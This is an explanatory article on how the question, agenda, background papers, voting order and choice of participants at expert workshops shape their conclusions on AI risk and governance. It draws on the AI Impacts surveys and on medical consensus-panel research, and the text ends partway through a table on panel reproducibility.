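# How workshop design shapes expert conclusions about AI risk and governance

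## What is an expert workshop, and where can its design change the result?

An expert workshop is a meeting of invited specialists who work towards a shared written result, such as a ranked list, a set of ratings or a report. Governments, foundations and research institutes hold these meetings when somebody has to decide before research can settle the matter. Medicine has used formal versions since the 1950s, for instance to agree on which patients should have an operation when no good trial exists. Officials and funders now use expert workshops for AI, where many questions concern systems that nobody has built yet.

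Later readers cite a workshop's written result, or output, as expert opinion and seldom know how the organisers worded the question, whom they invited or who wrote the output. Each of those choices can change the conclusion. *Consensus development methods, and their use in clinical guideline development* (Murphy, Black and colleagues, 1998), a review for Britain's National Health Service, describes consensus methods as a way of making policy decisions rather than creating new knowledge. According to the review, a group at best makes good use of the information it already has, and it can pool its ignorance as well as its knowledge.

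### The main formats

The open convening is the loosest format. *GATHER: The Art and Science of Effective Convening* (2014), a guidebook by Noah Rimland Flower and Anna Muoio that the Rockefeller Foundation co-published, uses "convening" for a gathering whose attendees join in a collective effort with a specific shared purpose. People talk as a whole group and in small groups, and the output is usually a summary of themes or a list of priorities. Murphy and colleagues note that when a group simply talks, only one person can speak at a time, powerful members may dominate, and the wish to agree can end the discussion before anyone has looked at the alternatives.

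The nominal group technique separates thinking from talking to avoid this. *How to use the nominal group and Delphi techniques* (McMillan, King and Tully, 2016) describes four stages: participants write down ideas in silence, a facilitator collects them one by one round the table, the group clarifies them, and everyone votes or ranks. Medical panels often use a variant in which members rate a ready-made list alone, discuss the ratings, then rate it alone again. In the version from the US research institute RAND, nine experts rate each possible use of a treatment from 1 to 9. The panel counts as agreeing on an item if no more than two members' ratings fall outside the same three-point band (1–3, 4–6 or 7–9). The output is a score for every item.

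In a Delphi study, the participants never meet. They answer anonymous questionnaires, see a summary of the group's answers, and may revise their own over further rounds. RAND introduced the method in the 1950s to pool forecasts about new technologies. The result is a group estimate or a set of statements that enough participants accept.

A consensus conference works more like a jury trial. The US National Institutes of Health held the first in 1977. Specialists present the evidence to a panel of about ten people, who question them in public and then withdraw to write a statement. *ACcurate COnsensus Reporting Document (ACCORD) explanation and elaboration* (Logullo, van Zuuren and colleagues, 2024) describes the panel as balanced and neutral, so the people who know the subject best do not decide the conclusions.

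A tabletop exercise is a discussion built around a scripted emergency. In the basic version described in FEMA's *Exercise Descriptions*, the scenario stays fixed, the facilitator gives the players a list of problems, and somebody records how they resolve each one. State of Tennessee's *Exercise Types* says the purpose is to improve understanding, change perceptions and identify strengths and weaknesses. These aims do not include estimating how likely the emergency is, which matters for exercises such as RAND's on AI crises.

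Organisers can produce a signed statement without a meeting, by circulating a text and publishing it with the names of those who endorse it. The result shows who was willing to sign that wording, but not how many people declined or what the signatories would have written unprompted. Organisers often combine formats. The Singapore Consensus of 2025, on research priorities in AI safety, combined a conference with a published text.

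### One workshop, from grant to report

Suppose a foundation pays an institute to hold a two-day workshop of 24 people on governing AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision. This workshop is invented, but the comparisons at each step come from real workshops.

The institute begins by choosing the question. The Rockefeller Foundation's *The Convening Playbook* (2026) lists a clear purpose as the first planning step, before the agenda and the partners. Our institute settles on "Which five measures should governments adopt first?", which assumes that governments should act. If it had asked "What do we not yet understand about agents?", the same 24 people would have written a research agenda. The institute also chooses the order of questions. *Violet Teaming in Practice* (Batalis, Connors and colleagues, 2026) describes a workshop on AI for detecting disease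 outbreaks in which groups first proposed useful capabilities, then looked for ways to misuse them, then planned how to put them into service. The organisers report that this sequence led groups to work on fixing the weaknesses they found. Because the groups had begun by arguing for the technology, they had little reason to drop it.

The institute then invites 60 people and 24 accept. The 36 who don't come probably differ from those who do. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) documents this stage unusually well. RAND and Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI systems, invited 30 experts to early interviews and spoke to five. They found the 14 participants for their later workshop through professional networks and individual outreach. Seven came from industry, four from government and three from civil society. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness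 in AI* (2026) acknowledges that most of its workshop participants were based in the United States and that selection bias may have influenced the findings.

Two weeks before the meeting, the institute sends out a background paper with 15 draft measures. Gekker and colleagues did something similar. They drew on interviews to compile a starting list of 60 possible projects, which participants received in advance. After participants added ideas and the researchers removed duplicates, the list had 68 projects. Most of the projects the group rated were probably on the organisers' list before anyone arrived.

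The 24 then split into four groups of six, and someone has to decide who sits together. Batalis and colleagues tried to put at least one technologist, one subject specialist, one policy expert and one security expert in every group. In *Interactive AI and Human Behavior* (2025), the organisers formed three groups around areas of expertise. In *Engaged AI Governance* (2026), a 90-minute workshop for eight staff on the EU's AI Act, the organisers balanced knowledge and seniority. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* reports that mixed groups sometimes gave up technical detail to keep everyone in the conversation.

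Each table has a facilitator, and the institute writes a facilitation guide for all four. If the guide allots ten minutes to benefits and forty to dangers, the notes will contain more dangers. The institute also has to decide when a facilitator should step in. In *Organising stakeholder workshops in research and innovation* (2017), Nielsen, Bryndum and Bedsted describe helping to run five European workshops and debating whether to interrupt heated arguments. When the facilitator held back, participants returned to the topic by themselves. In the evaluations, some complained of too much steering and others of too little.

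On the second day everyone rates the measures. If 18 of the 24 support a licensing scheme, it goes into the report as agreed under a 70 per cent consensus threshold, which needs 17 people, but not under an 80 per cent threshold, which needs 20. The rating scale matters as much. Gekker and colleagues collected importance ratings from 1 to 5, then converted them to −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100 to match the wording of their scoring guide. Suppose ten people rate two projects. If all ten give the first a 4, it averages 4.0. If three give the second a 5 and seven give it a 3, it averages 3.6 and ranks lower. After conversion the first scores 10 and the second 30.7, so the second ranks higher. The organisers chose a conversion that favours enthusiasm from a few over mild approval from all, which may be right for finding neglected but vital work.

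The choice of ranking criterion changed their results even more. A hub of shared security resources ranked first for cost-effectiveness, although its importance score of 8.75 was the lowest of the 20 projects in the final tables. A national strategy for deterring theft and sabotage of AI ranked first for importance, at 46.89, but did not make the top ten for cost-effectiveness.

After the meeting, two of the institute's staff turn the notes into a report. They decide which remarks count as themes, which proposals to merge and whether to mention the two people who objected throughout. Gekker and colleagues merged three related projects into one and added the eleventh-ranked project, on cost-effectiveness, to restore the balance between their two lists. They also recruited experts to write the sections, who drew on their own knowledge as well as the discussion. The ranking therefore comes from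 the panel, but much of the detailed advice comes from the section authors. The paper discloses that Irregular, which helped to design the method, sells services that several recommendations would favour, and RAND gave that disclosure to the independent reviewers.

The last design choice is how participants sign off on the text. The institute can ask all 24 to approve it, invite comments, or simply print their names at the back, and a reader who sees the names may not know which it did. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an advisory panel with nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations gave only technical feedback and endorsed no policy. *AI Can Do Your Homework. Now What?* (2026), a report on university computing assessment, was drafted by nine conveners from notes and transcripts, then reviewed by the facilitator of each room, who was also a convener.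 Participants are named only if they asked to be, so the list of names doesn't show who agreed with the conclusions.

### Faithful, repeatable, true

People who ask whether a workshop's conclusion is "reliable" may mean any of three things. A conclusion is faithful if it reports what the participants thought, repeatable if a similar panel given the same task would have reached it too, and true if it describes the world correctly. A conclusion can easily have one of these qualities without the others. The institute's staff might record the views of their 24 guests perfectly, a second 24 might rank the measures differently, and both groups might be wrong about what the measures would achieve.

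Faithfulness is the easiest to check, either by comparing the report with the private ratings or by asking the participants whether it reflects their views. Checking repeatability requires parallel panels, which are separate groups given the same task and method. Murphy and colleagues describe a 1997 study by Bernstein and colleagues in which an American and a Dutch panel judged when patients should have coronary angioplasty, a procedure to widen a blocked heart artery. The Americans called 1.1 per cent of the cases inappropriate and the Dutch 37 per cent. The two panels gave the same verdict on 64 per cent of cases, but at those rates they would agree by chance on about 63 per cent, since both would accept 0.989 × 0.63 of the cases and both would reject 0.011 × 0.37. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.03 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

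Bernstein and colleagues could get closer to checking whether the panels were right by comparing both with a decision model, which calculates the better option from the probabilities and values of the outcomes. The Dutch panel's kappa with the model was 0.83 and the American panel's was 0.00. A model can be wrong too. Murphy and colleagues also suspect that differences between countries in money, and perhaps in the risk of lawsuits, explain such gaps better than different readings of the science. Still, the model allowed the doctors' judgments to be compared with something outside the panel.

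That outside standard is often missing for AI risk. Murphy and colleagues name five ways to judge whether a consensus method gives valid answers, and each has problems here.

- Researchers can test the method on questions with known answers, such as the diameter of Jupiter. Success there does not show that it works for judgements of a different kind.
- They can wait and see whether a forecast comes true. This works for a claim with a date on it, such as a score that AI systems will reach by next year. It works badly for a claim that a measure will prevent a catastrophe. If governments adopt the measure and no catastrophe follows, the panel may have been right, or there may have been no danger.
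- They can compare the conclusion with existing research, but organisers tend to call a workshop because the research is thin.
- They can check that the ratings are consistent with each other. A panel can be consistent and mistaken.
- They can look at whether anyone acts on the result, which may have little to do with its quality.

Some of the questions have no correct answer. Murphy and colleagues separate technical questions, which have a correct answer even if nobody has found it, from value questions about competing social goals, and say that people often ignore the difference. Whether licensing would slow the spread of dangerous models is a technical question, but whether that is worth the cost to small developers is a value question. The institute's question "Which five measures first?" involves both, so a single rating from 1 to 5 cannot show whether participants disagreed about the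 technical part or the values.

### What kinds of evidence exist

The best evidence that a design choice matters comes from experiments in which researchers randomly assign people to groups that differ in one feature and compare the results. Most such experiments have used students or members of the public. Parallel panels, mostly of doctors, come closer to real expert work but are expensive. Murphy and colleagues found that comparisons of consensus groups in health often involved only two groups. When two panels differ in nationality, budget and membership at once, nobody can tell which difference changed the result. Observers can also sit in on a meeting and record who speaks and who changes their mind. This shows how the group reached its result, but not what another design would have produced.

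Most of the evidence on AI workshops comes from organisers' own accounts, which show what the organisers chose but are weak evidence of what difference it made. Batalis and colleagues report that their groups found the AI tools under discussion of little use for designing pathogens, and saw more danger in false alarms that could hide a real attack. They credit the workshop's format for this finding, but no other group discussed the same tools in a different format, so it could equally be due to the choice of participants. The organisers also expect outputs to vary with topic, experts and scenario. Nielsen and colleagues ran their workshop five times, but they changed the design after the first and kept adjusting it. Many organisers publish less than either team. Logullo and colleagues, who wrote a reporting checklist for consensus studies in health, found that authors often describe their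 methods poorly.

It is hard to say in advance whether findings about students and doctors carry over to AI experts. Psychologists have found that people strongly committed to an opinion are harder to persuade. Many AI specialists have argued for their views in public for years, so they should be harder to persuade than student volunteers. But psychologists have also found that people rely most on the judgement of others when the facts are ambiguous. The behaviour of machines that do not exist yet is highly ambiguous, which should make AI experts easier to persuade.

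## Can the question, the agenda and the background papers decide the answer?

An organiser can change a group's conclusion without changing anyone's preferences. For example, when a group chooses among three options by majority vote, the order of the votes can determine which option wins.

### The order of the votes

Suppose the institute's 24 guests must recommend one approach to AI agents: licensing (L), liability law (B) or voluntary standards (V). Eight guests rank the options L-B-V from best to worst, eight rank them B-V-L, and eight rank them V-L-B. The facilitator holds a vote between two of the options, then a second vote between the winner and the third.

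Licensing beats liability, liability beats voluntary standards, and voluntary standards beat licensing, each by 16 votes to 8. This is a voting cycle, so the result depends on which pair the group votes on first.

| First vote | Winner | Second vote | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing v liability | Licensing | Licensing v voluntary standards | Voluntary standards |
| Liability v voluntary standards | Liability | Liability v licensing | Licensing |
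| Voluntary standards v licensing | Voluntary standards | Voluntary standards v liability | Liability |

The option left out of the first vote wins. A facilitator who favours licensing therefore only has to propose a first vote between the other two, which would seem like a routine procedural step. The institute can then truthfully report that two-thirds of the experts backed licensing in the final vote. A 70 per cent consensus threshold would prevent this but also leave the institute with nothing to recommend.

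The guests might anticipate how the order of votes will affect the result and vote strategically. In the top row of the table, the eight who like licensing best and voluntary standards least can work out that licensing will lose the final. If they vote for liability instead, liability wins the first round 16 to 8 and then beats voluntary standards. But a facilitator who expects this can still get any of the three results by choosing a different order. Ordeshook and Schwartz, in *Agendas and the Control of Political Outcomes*, describe a body of theory in which strategic voting considerably reduces the power of whoever sets the agenda. That theory assumed one special type of agenda. When they allowed every type that common parliamentary practice permits, the agenda had more influence.

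Cycles are probably uncommon. If three people ranked three options at random, 12 of the 216 possible combinations, or under 6 per cent, would form a cycle. No cycle can form if everyone places the options on the same line from strict to lax and likes each option less the further it is from their own position.

An agenda can steer a group even without a cycle if it sorts the options into bundles. Suppose nine guests rank the options L-B-V, nine rank them V-B-L and six rank them B-L-V. Liability is now the compromise, and it would beat either rival 15 to 9. But the facilitator opens with "Should liability law be our main tool?" Only six people rank it first, so if everyone holds out for their first choice, the group votes no, 18 to 6. Licensing then beats voluntary standards 15 to 9. The workshop recommends licensing, although 15 of the 24 guests preferred liability.

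*A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (Plott and Levine, 1978) describes a real decision with this structure. Plott and Levine belonged to a large flying club that was about to vote on the size and make-up of its aircraft fleet. Earlier meetings had cut the options from hundreds of thousands to a few hundred. Members disagreed strongly about these, and the club was to choose by majority vote in a single meeting. Comparing even 300 fleets two at a time would take 44,850 votes, so somebody had to group them. Plott and Levine had their own preferences about the fleet and a chance to shape the agenda.

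Michael Levine and Charles Plott modelled mathematically how an agenda influences a group, applied the model to a real decision and tested it in several series of experiments. In their 1975 working paper, *On Using the Agenda to Influence Group Decisions*, they claim that the way a group bundles its options for adoption or elimination is a major determinant of what it chooses, and that this influence is systematic enough to model. In their 1978 paper, they conclude that within a range of circumstances it appears possible to control a group's decision by controlling only the agenda.

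The claim is strong, but Plott and Levine acknowledged that they did not know how wide its range was or the exact principles behind the effect. The club's vote is weak evidence by itself, since no second club voted on the same fleets under another agenda. The experiments are stronger evidence because a researcher can give groups the same options and vary only the agenda. However, they don't show what would happen among specialists who know each other, can object to the agenda and will have to defend the result at home.

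Participants may not notice that the workshop's design is steering them. Plott and Merlob's *Mechanism Design with Public Goods* reports later experiments in which a designer could use subcommittees, chairpersons and voting rules to steer group decisions towards the designer's own preferences. The participants thought the procedure was fair. Positive feedback forms therefore don't show that an agenda was neutral.

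Most AI workshops don't hold knockout votes. When participants rate every item privately, as in the panel that RAND and Irregular ran on AI security, no item can drop out because of its place in the order. But the organisers still choose the wording, and the best evidence on its effects comes from AI researchers.

### The wording of the question

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, surveyed AI researchers about the future of their field in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports the 2023 wave, which surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. Its forecasts are now outdated. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of more recent predictions and found that AI experts had underestimated the pace of progress. The 2023 wave is still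 very useful as an experiment on wording, because the organisers randomly assigned respondents different versions of the same question.

Some respondents gave dates for "high-level machine intelligence", which the survey defined as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Others gave dates for "full automation of labor", the point when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. An occupation consists of tasks, so the two milestones ought to fall close together, but the years by which the combined forecast gave each a 50 per cent chance were about seventy years apart.

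| Survey wave | All tasks | All occupations |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

A newspaper could have used the same survey to report that AI researchers expected machines to match human workers either by the middle of this century or early in the next one. Between 2016 and 2022, the forecast date moved a year earlier for the question about tasks and 28 years later for the question about occupations.

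Wording may not fully explain the gap. Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before the question about occupations, respondents gave dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then had to think of a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking of such a job probably leads people to give a later date for all occupations. Grace and colleagues say they do not know what accounts for the gap. The cause hardly matters to a workshop organiser, who chooses both the wording of a question and the exercises that come before it.

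Another comparison in the survey is cleaner, because both groups were asked about the same milestone with the same definition. Half the respondents were given fixed years, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and estimated the probability that machines would reach the milestone by each. The other half were given probabilities of 10, 50 and 90 per cent and estimated how many years it would take to reach each. The estimated chance of high-level machine intelligence reached 50 per cent after 34 years with fixed years, but after 17 with fixed probabilities. Fixed years also produced later dates in 2016 and 2022.

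The 17-year difference was larger than the 13 years by which the combined forecast moved in roughly the year before the 2023 survey, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT. But even the later of the two 2023 answers, 34 years, was sooner than the combined 2022 forecast of 37 years, which makes the shift between the two surveys more credible than either date.

Turning the answers into one date also involves choices. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each respondent's three pairs of years and probabilities, then averaged the curves. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both steps require judgements by the analyst.

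Some changes of wording had little effect. Half the 2023 respondents saw a definition of AI safety research with an extra example, about bias in AI, and this did not affect how much priority they wanted the research to have. The survey also had three versions of its question on the chance that AI causes human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. One was general, one specified that humans would be unable to control AI systems, and one set a limit of 100 years. The medians were all 5 or 10 per cent. The share of people who gave at least a 10 per cent chance was 47 per cent for the general version, 51 per cent for loss of control and 41 per cent for the version with a time limit. Loss of control is only one way AI could cause these outcomes, so people should not rate it as more likely than the general version, but random variation could explain a gap that small.

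Changing the answer format may matter far more. In 2023 Karger and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute showed some respondents examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, then asked them for the probability of extinction in the form "1 in X". These respondents' estimates were 750,000 times lower than those given as ordinary percentages, according to *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025).

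If that result held for AI researchers, it would undermine the most widely quoted figure in the field, the median of 5 per cent. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its survey methods argues that it probably does not. A respondent who believes the chance is 0.0001 per cent, and feels obliged to enter a whole number, would enter 0 or 1, not 5. Researchers who have thought a lot about the subject give similar or somewhat higher figures than those who have not, but their figures should be lower if reflection exposed the error. As far as AI Impacts knows, the effect has appeared only once, and nobody has shown that the "1 in X" answers are more accurate. The lightning example could lower people's estimates, just as a scale from 0 to 100 could raise them. These replies are reasonable, but a direct test on AI researchers would be stronger evidence.

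A question can also be clear to the people who answer it but misstated in the write-up. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a monthly panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and skilled forecasters. It asked them to predict what share of the panel would say, in 2030, that events most resembled a "rapid" scenario of AI progress. The average answer was 23 per cent, which the institute first published as the chance of rapid progress. But that average could mean a 23 per cent chance that the whole panel says "rapid", or near-certainty that about a quarter of the panel will. After critics pointed out the difference, the institute restored the original wording to its report.

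All this makes newer surveys hard to compare with the 2023 one. In October 2025, AI Impacts still described the results of its 2024 wave as "coming soon". The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* covers a wave from April and May 2026, with a different panel and different questions. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, describes a survey in which more than half the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. In the 2023 survey only 35 per cent chose a slower pace, but respondents were choosing the rate of global progress that would make them most optimistic, and the slowest option was "much slower", not a stop. Opinion may well have shifted a great deal in three years, but those two percentages can't show how much.

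Reusing a question from an earlier survey does not guarantee comparable answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a poll at Harvard that adapted the general extinction question from the AI Impacts survey. Before the event began, the audience's median answer was 50 per cent, against 5 per cent among the AI researchers in the earlier survey. The organisers had added the word "unimpeded" in brackets and asked people to choose a range instead of giving a number. They also polled more than two years after the original survey, and their respondents had chosen to attend an event on the subject. They list all of these as possible causes of the difference, but the data cannot separate them.

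### What the organisers put on the list

Workshops usually ask people to judge items on a list, and medical researchers have studied these lists for longer than AI researchers have. Murphy and colleagues collected the evidence up to 1998.

In one study, Fischhoff and colleagues (1978) gave car mechanics and novices a branching checklist of reasons why a car might fail, with some branches missing. The checklist looked complete, and the mechanics as well as the novices failed to consider the causes it left out. This is a serious worry for any workshop that sends out a draft list, as RAND and Irregular did. The AI Impacts survey shows a similar pattern. It gave 1,345 researchers eleven worrying scenarios and a space to add another, and only 115 used the space. The eleven may have covered everything that mattered, or people may have stopped looking for others.

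Splitting an item into parts makes it look more likely. Redelmeier and colleagues (1995) asked doctors to estimate the probabilities of possible diagnoses for a patient with abdominal pain. One group saw two named diagnoses and "neither", and gave "neither" 50 per cent. Another group saw "neither" split into two further named diagnoses and a remainder, and gave those three a total of 69 per cent, although they covered the same possibilities. Similarly, a background paper that divides "misuse of AI" into bioweapons, cyberattacks, fraud and surveillance, but leaves "accidents" as a single line, will probably make misuse look more likely.

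Longer lists of options can also discourage action. Redelmeier and Shafir (1995) described a patient with osteoarthritis to two groups of doctors. In the group that could prescribe only one drug, 72 per cent prescribed it, but in the group that could choose between two, only 53 per cent prescribed either, apparently because some doctors found it hard to decide between them. An organiser who puts two similar licensing schemes on the ballot could reduce support for licensing in the same way.

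Participants also fill in whatever the question leaves out. Brook and colleagues (1988) asked American and British doctors to rate when patients should have two heart procedures. The British group placed 46 per cent of the uses in a lower category than the Americans did and only 2 per cent in a higher one. As with the Dutch and American panels, Murphy and colleagues suspect that unstated assumptions about money contributed to the difference, but they found no study that had tested this by varying the stated budget. They advise organisers to state such assumptions. A workshop on AI policy involves many, including whether other countries will adopt the same measure and whether the regulator will have competent staff.

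Organisers also choose whether to ask for an overall verdict or for its components. Silverstein and Ballard had nine panel members rate directly when surgeons should repair a weakened main artery, and separately estimate patients' chances of survival with and without the operation. Surgery was appropriate in 36 per cent of the situations according to the direct ratings, but in 49 per cent according to the same people's survival estimates. Agreement between the two methods was poor (kappa 0.28). Oddone and colleagues (1994) compared overall ratings with a calculation that also included the value panel members placed on each outcome, and found a close match (correlation 0.88). An overall rating evidently mixes facts with values. The AI Impacts survey asked how much "concern" each of its eleven scenarios deserved, and Grace and colleagues concede that the answers cannot show whether people found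 a scenario likely, disastrous or both.

A further problem for AI panels is that judgements about situations which rarely or never occur may be less reliable. Murphy and colleagues suspect this, although their review found no research on it. In a study by Park and colleagues (1989), under 3 per cent of the 300 theoretical uses of a heart test accounted for more than half the patients who had it. Doctors can limit a list to the cases they see in practice, but a panel on the loss of control over future AI has no such cases to draw on.

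The experiments that changed the list, with the mechanics and the doctors who diagnosed or prescribed, did not involve consensus panels. The other studies used panels, but none gave similar panels differently worded questions to see whether the conclusions changed. Murphy and colleagues put the framing of the question first among their research priorities. Their advice on what to mention in a question carries their lowest grade, C, for experienced common sense. Discussion might correct a bad list, since only one mechanic has to remember the missing branch, but it might also spread the error if everyone has studied the same list beforehand.

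Background papers have been tested even less. Murphy and colleagues recommend, on limited evidence, sending participants a review of the research early. They also consider it common sense that people absorb tables more easily than prose and pay more attention to the dimensions a table sets out. An organiser who tabulates each policy's cost but not its effect on small developers therefore influences the ratings. Grading the quality of the studies reduces the reviewer's bias somewhat but may not remove it. Raine and others later varied whether medical panels received a literature review, in an experiment discussed with the evidence on panel membership. At AI conferences the background paper is sometimes a draft of the conclusions, which gives it more influence than any literature review.

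### Two changes that made no visible difference

Not every design choice matters. Nesta, a British innovation foundation, ran 36 workshops on AI in public services between July and November 2025, with 280 members of the public who broadly reflected the UK population. It randomly assigned them to workshops, which all used the same materials and facilitation guide, and measured their attitudes before and after. Nesta used the series for two experiments.

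*We dropped the expert Q&A from half our workshops. It barely mattered* reports an experiment in which half the workshops could question an independent AI expert and the other half could not. Attitudes towards AI in public services rose by about 0.39 points on a scale from 1 to 5, with no meaningful difference between the two halves. Ratings of the discussion's quality did not differ either. Enjoyment was 0.20 points higher with the expert, but this could easily be chance (p = 0.27).

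Nesta's *We tested deliberation's biggest assumption. It didn't hold up* compared 18 in-person workshops in Newcastle, Birmingham and London with 18 online. Attitudes again shifted similarly in both formats. People enjoyed the in-person workshops more, rating them 9.26 out of 10 against 8.75 for the online ones (p = 0.007).

These are randomised comparisons of whole workshops, which are rare, and they should make organisers worry less about the venue and the guest speaker. They do not show that information has no effect, because every participant, with or without a live expert, watched nine short animated videos. Nesta had made these with experts after researching the questions people were likely to ask. It suggests that the videos had already answered many of those questions, so the live expert had little to add.

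The measures were also blunt. Ratings of the discussion averaged 4.76 out of 5, which left little room for either format to score higher than the other. The attitude score averaged five statements, including ones on trust, comfort and self-rated knowledge, so opposing changes could have cancelled out. Nesta did not test whether participants ended up better informed or reasoned better. It argues that a study able to detect a half-point difference in enjoyment would probably have detected any important difference elsewhere. But enjoyment was rated on a ten-point scale and attitudes on a five-point scale, and each format had only 18 workshops, so the study could have missed a modest effect.

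Specialists might also react differently from the public. They know more already, so an expert session could matter even less to them, or they might use it to challenge a claim in the pre-read that the public would accept. Nesta showed the same videos in all 36 workshops, so its result doesn't show whether the choice of material decides the answer. Testing that would require showing different workshops different accurate videos on the same topic and comparing their conclusions.

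## How much depends on which experts are invited?

Medical researchers have tested this by experiment. Rosalind Raine, Andrew Hutchings and colleagues convened 16 groups of about eleven English clinicians each, and varied who was invited, the background paper and the stated budget at the same time. They published the main results in 2004. The groups judged when cognitive behavioural therapy, behavioural therapy, a brief psychodynamic therapy and antidepressants suit patients with chronic back pain, irritable bowel syndrome or chronic fatigue syndrome.

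Half of the 16 groups contained only general practitioners (GPs), and half mixed GPs with mental health professionals. Half received a systematic review of the research. Half assumed the resources that the National Health Service really has, and half assumed ideal ones. Two groups worked under each of the eight possible combinations. This factorial design can test each condition's effect with the same 16 groups, because the groups with a review and the groups without one were split the same way on membership and assumed resources. Members rated each scenario from 1 to 9 by post, met for a discussion that followed a written protocol, then rated every scenario again in private.

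The groups agreed with the research evidence on 51 per cent of 192 scenarios. They were more likely to agree with it if they had the review, if they contained only GPs, or if the evidence matched what clinicians already believed. The stated budget had no effect.

The budget result counts against Murphy and colleagues' suspicion that national panels disagree because of unstated assumptions about money. But talking therapies are much cheaper than heart surgery, so money may still matter where wrongly endorsing a treatment would cost more.

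The individual ratings help to explain why adding specialists took groups further from the evidence. Carpenter, Hutchings and colleagues (2007), in *An experimental study of the influence of individual participant characteristics*, analysed them with those of four more groups that worked only by post, 346 people in all. For patients with chronic fatigue, mental health professionals rated cognitive behavioural therapy about 1.2 points higher than GPs did, and behavioural therapy about 0.6 points higher. GPs rated antidepressants and the psychodynamic therapy about 0.3 points higher than mental health professionals did. Each profession leaned towards the treatments closest to its own work. GPs prescribe antidepressants, and some said that they used psychodynamic principles in everyday practice.

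Meeting did not close these gaps. Between the two rounds both professions warmed to cognitive behavioural therapy, but the mental health professionals, who already liked it more, warmed by an extra 0.12 points. They also marked the psychodynamic therapy down by 0.21 points while the GPs did not move. By comparison, the literature review changed the movement between rounds by 0.16 points. (The paper contradicts itself on the direction. Its results show that groups with the review moved further towards treatment, while its discussion section says that the review reduced movement.)

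Age and sex mattered much less. Older participants were more doubtful about treating chronic fatigue, and women rated treatments higher under the ideal budget while men did not. Carpenter and colleagues think such differences would change a panel's conclusions only slightly. They tested many combinations of traits without correcting for the number of tests, so a few of the small effects could be due to chance.

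### The same spread around a different answer

The London team also tested whether the three design choices changed how much people disagreed. In *An experimental study of determinants of the extent of disagreement*, Hutchings, Raine and colleagues (2005) measured how far members' ratings lay, on average, from their group's median, or middle rating. None of the three choices changed this distance significantly (all p-values were above 0.3). The distance did depend on the treatment under discussion, and was smaller for the two behavioural therapies than for the other two treatments.

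The researchers concluded that formal consensus development was robust, because the extent of disagreement did not depend on how they ran it. Their conclusion holds for the spread of opinion, but the same experiment shows that a group's composition can change whether its answer fits the evidence. The two findings are compatible because groups with the same spread of opinion can reach different answers.

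According to *SEaRCH™ expert panel process*, RAND panels call a treatment appropriate if the median rating is 7 to 9 and uncertain if it is 4 to 6, provided members do not seriously disagree. Suppose nine enthusiasts rate a treatment 6, 6, 7, 7, 7, 7, 7, 8 and 8, and nine sceptics each rate it three points lower, at 3, 3, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 5 and 5. The medians are 7 and 4, and the average distance from the median is 0.44 in both panels. Both pass RAND's test of agreement, because only two ratings in each fall outside the three-point range containing the median. The enthusiasts could therefore truthfully report an expert consensus that the treatment is appropriate, and the sceptics could report one that its value is uncertain.

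If 90 per cent of a workshop's guests supported a measure, that shows how alike the guests were, but very little about what other guests would have said.

Averages can also hide the effect. Across all the scenarios, neither the review nor the mix of professions significantly shifted the median ratings. But a group that follows the evidence more closely may raise its ratings of some treatments and lower its ratings of others, and those shifts can cancel out.

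### People who perform the procedure

Other medical panels show the same tendency. *A systematic review of factors affecting the judgments produced* (Hutchings and Raine, 2006) covers 22 studies that compared participants within groups and 30 that compared whole groups. Practitioners who perform a procedure tend to consider it appropriate more often than those who don't. People subject to a set of performance criteria are more critical of them than others are. The reviewers found no clear pattern by nationality and little general evidence that participants' characteristics matter, apart from specialty.

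Eccles, Grimshaw and colleagues (2012) report in *Developing clinical practice guidelines* that mixed panels made more conservative recommendations than single-discipline panels in all five of the studies that compared them, but that no gold standard shows which panels were right. This seems to conflict with the London experiment, where the single-discipline groups did better against the evidence. But GPs do not usually deliver the behavioural therapies, so a GP-only group left out those treatments' main providers. The results probably depend on how many people in the room make their living from the thing under discussion, which the number of disciplines measures poorly.

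Surgeons may favour operations because they are paid for them and have built careers on them, which would be a reason to invite fewer surgeons. They may also have learned things that others don't know from seeing how patients recover, which would be a reason to invite more. Medical panels have mostly been unable to tell these explanations apart, and the same problem comes up with staff of AI companies.

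Differences between panels sometimes hardly matter in practice. *Reproducibility of measures of overuse of cataract surgery by three physician panels* (1999) compares panels that rated 2,894 scenarios. A panel of eye surgeons rated 0.4 per cent of them inappropriate, against 6.6 per cent for a mixed panel that also met in person. When the researchers applied the ratings to 1,020 real operations, both panels approved 92 per cent, because the scenarios they disputed rarely occurred. AI panels have no similar record of real cases to check their judgements against.

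### Would a second panel agree?

In *The Reproducibility of a Method to Identify the Overuse and Underuse*, Shekelle, Kahan and colleagues (1998) tested what happens with RAND's method when the selection rule stays the same but the people change. Specialty societies nominated experts, and the researchers drew panels of nine from the nominees by stratified random sampling, a lottery within categories that keeps the panels' make-up similar. Three panels rated the same scenarios for coronary revascularisation, which restores blood flow to the heart, and three others rated scenarios for hysterectomy.

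| Question | Agreement among the three panels | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Is the heart procedure inappropriate? | 95, 94 and 96% | 0.52 |
| Is the heart procedure necessary? | 93, 92 and 92% | 0.83 |
| Is hysterectomy inappropriate? | 88, 70 and 74% | 0.51 |

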